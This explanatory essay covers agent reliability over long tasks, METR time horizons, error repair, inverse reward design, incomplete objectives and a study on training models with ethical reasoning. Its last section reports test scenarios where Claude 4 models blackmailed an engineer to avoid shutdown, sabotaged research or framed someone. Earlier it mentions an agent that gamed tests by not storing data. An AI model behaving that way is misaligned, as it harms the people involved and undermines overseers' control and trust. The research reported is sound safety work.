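The models might have been losing accuracy because the conversation was getting longer or because it now contained wrong answers. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with ones that had a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy on turn 100.

Both explanations were partly right. Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower on turn 100 than on turn 1. It fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect called self-conditioning. Models with over 200 billion parameters almost eliminated the first decline but still showed self-conditioning.

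One plausible reason is that these models have learned to continue a text in the most likely way, and a page of bad arithmetic is most likely to be followed by more bad arithmetic. In imitation learning terms, the model's own mistakes have taken it to a state where its training examples favor further mistakes.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3's "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. These models were trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. Like DAgger, this trains the model on situations its own actions produce, but with a score instead of an expert's corrections. Sinha and colleagues suggest this training as one possible cause. Another is that each turn's reasoning was deleted before the next, so the model worked out each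 answer afresh. Removing old turns from the history also helped ordinary models, but asking them to check their work helped only partly.

Writing out the reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. Without it, even the large models could add no more than about six numbers at once with 80 per cent accuracy. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the figures are mainly useful for showing how quickly an apparent limit rose. The addition task is also very artificial, though Sinha and colleagues report that self-conditioning is significant in more realistic tests too, including simulated web shopping. Another limitation is that their main measure gives no credit when a model notices a wrong total and corrects it.

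### Half-lives

Steps are hard to count in realistic work because there is no agreed definition of a step. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, instead measures a task's length by the time it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it estimates this time for each task, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from it. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50 per cent. An agent usually finishes a task much sooner than a person would.

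*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, found that the horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best agent at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a simple rule fitted the results fairly well. Each agent seemed to have a constant hazard, or the same chance of failing in each minute of the time a human would take, so its horizon was a half-life. Under this rule, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50 per cent chance on a one-hour task has a 25 per cent chance on a two-hour task and about 6 per cent on a four-hour one.

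The rule also predicts how much shorter a task must be for an agent to complete it more reliably. The 80 per cent horizon should be 0.32 times the 50 per cent horizon, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet the measured ratio was 0.25. The 99 per cent horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50 per cent horizon, and the 99.9 per cent horizon about a seven-hundredth. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one fails the whole task, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

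Human success rates did not fit the constant-hazard rule. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. Twelve hours is eight of these half-lives, so a constant hazard would have given them a 0.4 per cent chance on a twelve-hour task, but they succeeded more than 20 per cent of the time. Ord thought people might be better at correcting earlier errors, but also noted that pooling people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

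Ord has since abandoned the constant hazard for AI agents too, according to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Later analyses fitted a Weibull curve, in which the chance of completing a task of length t is

exp(−(t/s)^κ)

where s sets the scale. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant, and if κ is below 1, it appears to fall as the task goes on. One analysis put κ at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. With κ = 0.7, an agent with even odds on a one-hour task has a 32 per cent chance on a two-hour task, instead of 25.

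Zhao proves that the curve of average success against task length cannot show that agents fail less as they work through a task. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of eight hours, and the hazard never changes within any task. Average success is then 58 per cent at one hour and 45 per cent at two. A single constant hazard matching the one-hour figure would give 34 per cent at two hours. The hazard seems to fall only because most of the successes on longer tasks come from the easy ones.

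Zhao's experiments suggest that the hazard may be higher in longer tasks. Two open models did tasks at one length and at twice that length, and a program could check each step. In all four experiments, the models made more errors on the same opening steps when those steps were part of the longer task. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to cause the largest part of the difference. The tasks were artificial, so the results do not show what happens in METR's tasks, but they undermine the assumption that the first hour of a ten-hour task is like a one-hour task.

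### Horizons of 27 hours

By November 2026 the best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. An agent with a half-life of 59 minutes would succeed at a 27-hour task less than once in 100 million attempts. On Ord's original rule, the chance of failure per minute of human work has fallen from about 1.2 per cent to about 0.04 per cent. Compounding as described by pⁿ therefore sets no fixed limit on task length unless p stops improving.

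The trend is more certain than the exact horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting a 27-hour horizon anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

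A tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete is also harder to achieve from some starting points than from others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking a person between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A 50 per cent success rate would also be too low for most automated controllers. If the hazard is constant, a 27-hour horizon at 50 per cent success shrinks to about 23 minutes at 99 per cent. With κ = 0.7 it shrinks to about 4 minutes, because a curve with more successes on very long tasks also has more failures on short ones. Both figures are extrapolations, and the gap between them shows how much the horizon at high reliability depends on the shape of the curve, which nobody has settled.

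Agents succeed less often on real work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) on tasks that the company's researchers delegated to agents. In March, agents finished 23 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 13 per cent of those that would take four to eight. In October, they finished 46 and 35 per cent. The October figures imply a 50 per cent horizon of around two hours on this work, roughly a tenth of METR's. The researchers also changed what they delegated over those months, so better agents may explain only part of the improvement.

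OpenAI's success rates also fall more slowly with task length than they would under a constant hazard rate. At a constant rate, if agents succeed on 46 per cent of three-hour tasks, they should succeed on only 21 per cent of six-hour tasks. The longer tasks may have been easier per hour, as in Zhao's argument, or the agents may have been repairing some of their mistakes.

### Noticing and repairing errors

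The formula pⁿ treats every error as final, but programmers can fix most of their errors. When a program fails to run, the programmer reads the error message and corrects the code. Agents that write software can do the same. Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth in horizons partly to greater reliability and self-awareness in carrying out tasks, along with better reasoning and tool use.

A small change to the model shows how much this matters. Let an agent go wrong with a probability of 1 per cent at each step, and once it is off course, let it have a 20 per cent chance per step of noticing and putting things right. In the long run it is off course for a fraction

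0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20) ≈ 4.8 per cent

of the time, regardless of the length of the task. It therefore finishes a 693-step task in a correct state about 95 per cent of the time. Without repair, it would have a 0.1 per cent chance.

At an error rate of 1% per step, an agent has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a permanent error if every error is permanent, but about 7,000 steps if only one error in a hundred is. The overall error rate, which most single-step tests measure, is therefore a poor guide to performance on long tasks by itself. The share of errors that cannot be undone matters far more, and so does the chance of noticing the others. Recoverability also determined whether DAgger was worth using, since u was small if the expert could recover from a mistake and as large as T if recovery was impossible.

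Self-conditioning works against repair, because each mistake in an agent's context makes the next more likely. If an agent's error rate rises from 1 to 5 per cent while its context contains a mistake, it is more likely to make a second mistake before it has repaired the first. Success on a long task therefore depends on whether the agent repairs mistakes faster than it makes new ones.

### What the tasks leave out

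An agent needs a signal that something is wrong before it can repair an error, and METR's tasks are unusually good at providing one. Ord points out that software could score every task in the original set automatically. If a program can check the result, the agent can often write a similar check. The tasks also involved no interaction with other agents and few limits on resources. METR (2026) lists further limitations: all its tasks were self-contained and none involved a conversation with a person over several turns, although most projects that last for months require people to work together. Kwa and colleagues found much lower performance on less structured, "messier" tasks.

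METR's November tests included tasks that no program can score. According to Faisal, one was to design an evaluation that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff judged none of the results good enough to use. Claude Opus 5.5 came close, though every model a year earlier had fallen far short.

In a benchmark's environment model, nothing changes unless the agent changes it, and a failed attempt harms nobody. In real use, other people edit the same files, so a fact the agent checked an hour ago may no longer be true, as with the enactors in Amazon's DNS system. Payments and emails are harder to take back than lines of code. After an outage, thousands of copies of an agent may retry at once. Each difference raises the share of permanent errors or lowers the chance of noticing the others, so a horizon measured on self-contained tasks probably overstates how long an agent can work safely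 elsewhere. OpenAI's figures are consistent with this, though they cannot show which difference matters most.

Better error correction also does not prevent failures that an agent's task specification leaves out. The agent that sped up a key-value store by not storing the data had no error to notice, because neither its instructions nor its tests defined the missing data as an error.

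## Inverse reward design: objectives written for one environment

The agent that sped up the key-value store did well on an objective that made sense only for predictable test data. Designers run the same risk whenever they write a reward function, a rule that scores the situations an agent can reach. The agent then tries to maximise its score. Designers think of some typical situations, choose scores that lead to good behaviour there, and try them out. The rule also gives accidental scores to situations they never considered.

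*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the stated reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it given the environment the designer had in mind.

### A robot that has never seen lava

Suppose a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly while avoiding grass where possible. The designer expects only dirt and grass, so writes a reward function for those. Later the robot encounters lava. The reward function may give lava a default value that the designer never considered, or a classifier that has never seen lava may label it as something else. If the robot takes the reward literally, it may drive into the lava.

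The method assumes that designers are more likely to state a reward if it produces behaviour they really want in the training environment. Let r̃ be the stated reward and r a candidate for the true one. Let V(r, r̃) be the score, according to r, of what the robot does in the training environment when it follows r̃. The probability that a designer who wants r would state r̃ is

P(r̃ | r) = exp(β V(r, r̃)) / Z(r)

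where β is higher for designers who are better at choosing rewards, and Z(r) adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have stated. The robot multiplies this by P(r), the probability it gave the candidate beforehand, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Here is an invented example with two candidates. The stated reward is identical to A.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
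|---|---|---|
| Each dirt cell | −1 | −1 |
| Each grass cell | −3 | −3 |
| Each lava cell | −1 | −50 |
| Training route over 10 dirt cells | −10 | −10 |
| Training route over 6 grass cells | −18 | −18 |
| New route over 6 dirt cells and 2 lava cells | −8 | −106 |
| New route over 12 dirt cells | −12 | −12 |

In training, the stated reward sends the robot along the dirt route, which scores −10 under both candidates. Any other reward the designer could have stated would also have led to a route without lava, so Z is also the same for both. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, they still are. The designer's −1 for lava carries no information, because a different number would have changed nothing in training.

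The stated reward does carry information about grass. Suppose a candidate C scores grass at −1, the same as dirt. The grass route would then score −6 and beat the dirt route. Suppose also that β = 1 and that the designer chooses between one reward that leads the robot over dirt and another that leads it over grass. A designer who wanted C would choose the first only 1.8 per cent of the time, while a designer who wanted A or B would choose it 99.97 per cent of the time. The robot can therefore nearly rule out C, but it remains unsure about lava.

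### Planning for the worst candidate

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot compare each route's lowest score under any candidate. The lowest score is −106 for the lava route and −12 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour however unlikely B is. Choosing the route with the best average score can hide the danger. If B has a probability of 1 per cent, the lava route averages about −9, which is better than the detour's score.

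Comparing worst scores works only if the candidate objectives share a reference point. Adding 200 to every route's score under B changes none of B's preferences, but the lava route now scores 94 and the detour 188. Both routes then get their lowest scores under A, −8 for the lava route and −12 for the detour, so the robot crosses the lava. Measuring each score relative to the training route's score under the same objective fixes this, because the worst scores become −96 for the lava route and −2 for the detour. In a preliminary comparison, a reference point based on behaviour in training worked best, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the right choice to depend on the situation.

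The robot must also have B among its candidates. In practice it samples candidates at random, and 50 draws would miss one with a 1 per cent chance of being drawn each time about 60 per cent of the time. Taking the worst candidate separately at each step, instead of once for the whole route, proved much more reliable, because a sampled candidate then has to rate only one type of terrain as bad.

### Results on simulated terrain

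The experiments used small grid maps. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. The researchers counted how often a robot entered lava. In the simplest version, each type of terrain, including lava, had its own feature, a measured quantity that the reward can refer to. The cautious robot reliably avoided the lava, while a robot that took the stated reward literally often entered it.

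In another version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. In the test, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. Nothing in training showed which sensor the designer meant to rely on, so the cautious robot usually went to a target that both sensors recognised.

A harder version of the experiment had no feature for lava. The robot received 50 numbers for each cell, and the designer fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of the familiar terrain. With this method, the robot still avoided lava about as well as before. But every approach did much worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target. It labelled some lava cells as targets, and the evidence that they were unusual was lost. Uber's software had a similar weakness in Tempe, where it predicted a pedestrian's path from labels that did not fit.

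### Limits of the method

The method cannot help if the features do not distinguish the new condition from a familiar one. If lava and dirt gave identical readings, the robot would have no reason to be uncertain about lava. The candidate rewards can also be too simple. The experiments used weighted sums of features, and if the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell, probably no weighted sum would match what the designer wanted. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows any set of candidates for which the robot can approximately compute probabilities, but the set must still contain the true reward or something close to it.

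The robot can also be too cautious. It avoids unfamiliar lava, but would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, because some candidate reward function gives gold a terrible score. If half the terrain were new, it might find no acceptable route. A restrictive operational design domain has the same drawback.

Later researchers looked for good questions to ask the designer. According to *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), He and Dragan (2021) had the learner search for an unusual environment in which the stated reward fails, so that the designer can revise the reward. This lets the designer address some failures before the robot goes into service. But the learner can search only the environments that its simulator can produce, so it can't find failures involving lava if the simulator doesn't include lava.

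The original experiments were limited to small grids because the method requires so much computation. Each term in Z(r) requires working out what the robot would do under a different reward, and there may be infinitely many terms. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated the sum, either by sampling rewards or by treating the stated reward as a set of demonstrations. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) made the designer's work easier, but the probabilities are still approximate. The designer writes a separate reward for each training environment, and the robot treats each one as evidence about a single true reward.

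### When an objective omits something people value

The failure in the lava example might destroy one robot. A more general worry is that an optimiser will sacrifice anything its objective leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a theorem about when this happens in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021).

In one model, a state of the world consists of L attributes that a person values, and the person's utility U rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. A robot maximizes an objective that rises with some of the attributes and omits the rest. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could reduce one further, use the freed resources for something in its objective, and score higher.

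The main theorem gives the condition under which that final state is intolerable. For every level of utility u, the set of feasible states worth at least u must be closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Optimizing any incomplete objective will then eventually push utility below any given level, provided that an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

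Suppose there are two attributes, a and b, whose sum cannot exceed zero, and

U = −e^(−a) − e^(−b)

so each extra unit of an attribute is worth less than the last. At a = b = 0, utility is −2. A robot whose objective mentions only a keeps raising it at b's expense. After 5 units utility is about −148, and after 10 it is about −22,000. If U were simply a + b, the same trades would leave utility at zero forever. The theorem therefore needs something like diminishing returns, which is a reasonable assumption for most things people value.

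The assumption that losses have no floor is weaker, even in the paper's own example of a system that recommends content. Utility in the example is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose they start at 2, 4, 5 and 6, for a utility of 17. If the system maximises only revenue and engagement, it can first use spare resources to raise both to 4.4, which raises utility to 19.8. It then reduces diversity and community well-being to zero, and utility falls to 14.1.

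Diversity stops falling at zero because the system gains nothing by lowering it further. A diversity of −5 would use as much of the budget as a diversity of 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the example as meeting their theorem's conditions, but the theorem requires that lowering an attribute always frees resources, and lowering diversity below zero does not. The example shows that optimising an incomplete objective can help at first and do harm later, but it does not show that the harm is unlimited.

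The model also assumes that attributes always compete, but some support each other. A delivery robot rewarded per parcel has a reason to keep its battery healthy even if its objective doesn't mention the battery. The model also assumes that the robot optimises without limit. A thermostat has a very incomplete objective but too little power to do much damage.

One remedy in the paper is to keep every unmentioned attribute constant, so that any gain on the objective is a real gain. This is hard to do for attributes that nobody has listed. Another is to revise the objective regularly so that it covers whatever people currently value most per unit of resources. The proof that this helps assumes that the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. A recommendation system might meet the second condition, but the Ariane 5 control system would not have, because the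 failure took under three seconds.

An objective can fail even when it includes every attribute that matters, if it trades them off at the wrong rates. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, studied such objectives in response to an objection by Neth that the earlier theorem considered only objectives that ignore some attribute. For instance, a restaurant's software might have an objective that includes both meals served and customer satisfaction, but buy such cheap ingredients that satisfaction disappears. They prove that some such objective leads to an outcome worth no more than a given amount if and only if some efficient outcome, meaning one where no attribute can rise without another falling, is worth no more than that amount.

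Cross and colleagues also prove that if human values vary continuously over a bounded world, a catastrophic objective can pass any test that tolerates rare disagreement with those values. The objective they construct matches human values almost everywhere but has a narrow spike at the worst state. An optimiser powerful enough to find the spike will go to that state. They acknowledge that such an objective is unnatural and that the proof gives no estimate of how likely training is to produce one. The proof shows that passing such a test does not guarantee that an objective is safe, but it is weak evidence that a catastrophe will occur.

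*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a less contrived example. An agent receives a large reward M for reaching a goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the stated reward also includes M/20 for every step spent in a state that is useful only for reaching the goal, the agent gets more reward by staying in that state forever than by reaching the goal.

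### How people complete a contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, ask why people can give each other incomplete instructions all the time, usually without disaster. Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what happens in every possible circumstance, and they have long accepted that hardly anyone can write one. The parties cannot think of everything, drafting takes time, and a court cannot enforce terms about facts it has no way to check. Even a specific promise, such as delivering 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

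Rewards are incomplete for much the same reasons. Suppose a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room, and a vase appears in its path. The reward includes no penalty for breaking the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker whose contract doesn't cover vases either walks around it, knowing that breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed. Courts and shared norms in effect add an implied term to the contract.

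Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that a robust solution for AI must also draw on norms from outside the reward. A machine would need to predict how the community would judge an action in context, and count any predicted condemnation against the action. They do not suggest programming in a fixed list of norms, because the right answer varies. For example, if the boxes contain medicine for trauma patients, the worker should perhaps break the vase, unless the patients consider it sacred.

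*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, for which a complete contract would have to cover every possible input-output pair.

The argument is strong for requirement gaps but much weaker for model gaps. Almost any programmer would have told the key-value agent that a store must keep its data, so an agent that understood ordinary expectations could have supplied the missing requirement. But no one could have inferred Ariane 5's flight path from social norms, and a robot that mistakes a vase for a shadow will break it even if it knows that it shouldn't break vases.

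A learned predictor of social judgement also has a training environment, so it may be as unreliable about a new kind of action as the lava robot's reward was about lava. People have this problem too, but they can consult each other or go to court, and they bear the consequences if they guess wrong. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that such penalties are hard to transfer to machines.

### Cases and reasons

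Developers can train a language model on examples of correct behaviour or on explanations of why that behaviour is correct. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches at Anthropic. Their tests put a model in fictional situations where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude 4 models sometimes did these things.

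Kutasov and colleagues attribute this mainly to gaps in safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools, such as the ability to send email, but the tests required it to use them. They think that in situations the training didn't cover, the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. As with the stated score for lava, nobody had chosen this behaviour for the new setting.

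They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved across the three tests:

| Training data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| The same approach with about 85 million tokens | About 1% |
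| 3 million tokens of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The second and third rows give the clearest evidence for teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour. The model behaved well in every example in both sets, but the examples in the third row also discussed the values at stake. In the advice data, a person faced the dilemma and the model only answered questions, so the examples were much less like the tests. Answer quality mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour was 19 per cent when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave and why.

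Training on dilemmas like these tests produced good results on the tests but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did better in the audits. A developer who looked only at the original tests would have thought the problem almost solved, which is the same mistake as judging a reward by how well it works in the environment it was written for.

However, the audits do not cleanly separate the effect of the cases from the effect of the reasons. The larger set of dilemmas appears to have included ethical reasoning too, yet it did not produce the wider improvement. The advice data also differed in subject, format and editing. Explanations seem to have helped on familiar dilemmas, while a broader improvement seems to have also required less familiar material. Kutasov and colleagues also found that adding variety to ordinary safety conversations by including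 tool descriptions improved the test results, even though the model had no use for the tools.

They also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI, which cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent in one experiment. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success with a similar idea. In realistic conversations and agent tasks, models trained on documents about aligned AI behaved about the same as models trained on documents about misaligned AI. The models, documents and later training all differed between the two studies, so the disagreement does not show which of these matters.

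Seven months after the Claude study, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update leads with the needs of current safety work at Anthropic, so this is an insider's assessment. It is consistent with the earlier results, which showed that some training generalizes further than other training but did not show that any training generalizes everywhere.

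Checking whether a model acts on the reasons it has learned is also getting harder. The reasoning in the training examples was an explanation written for the user, and a model can learn to give a good explanation without relying on it when it acts. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which is one reason the team inspects models' internal activity directly.
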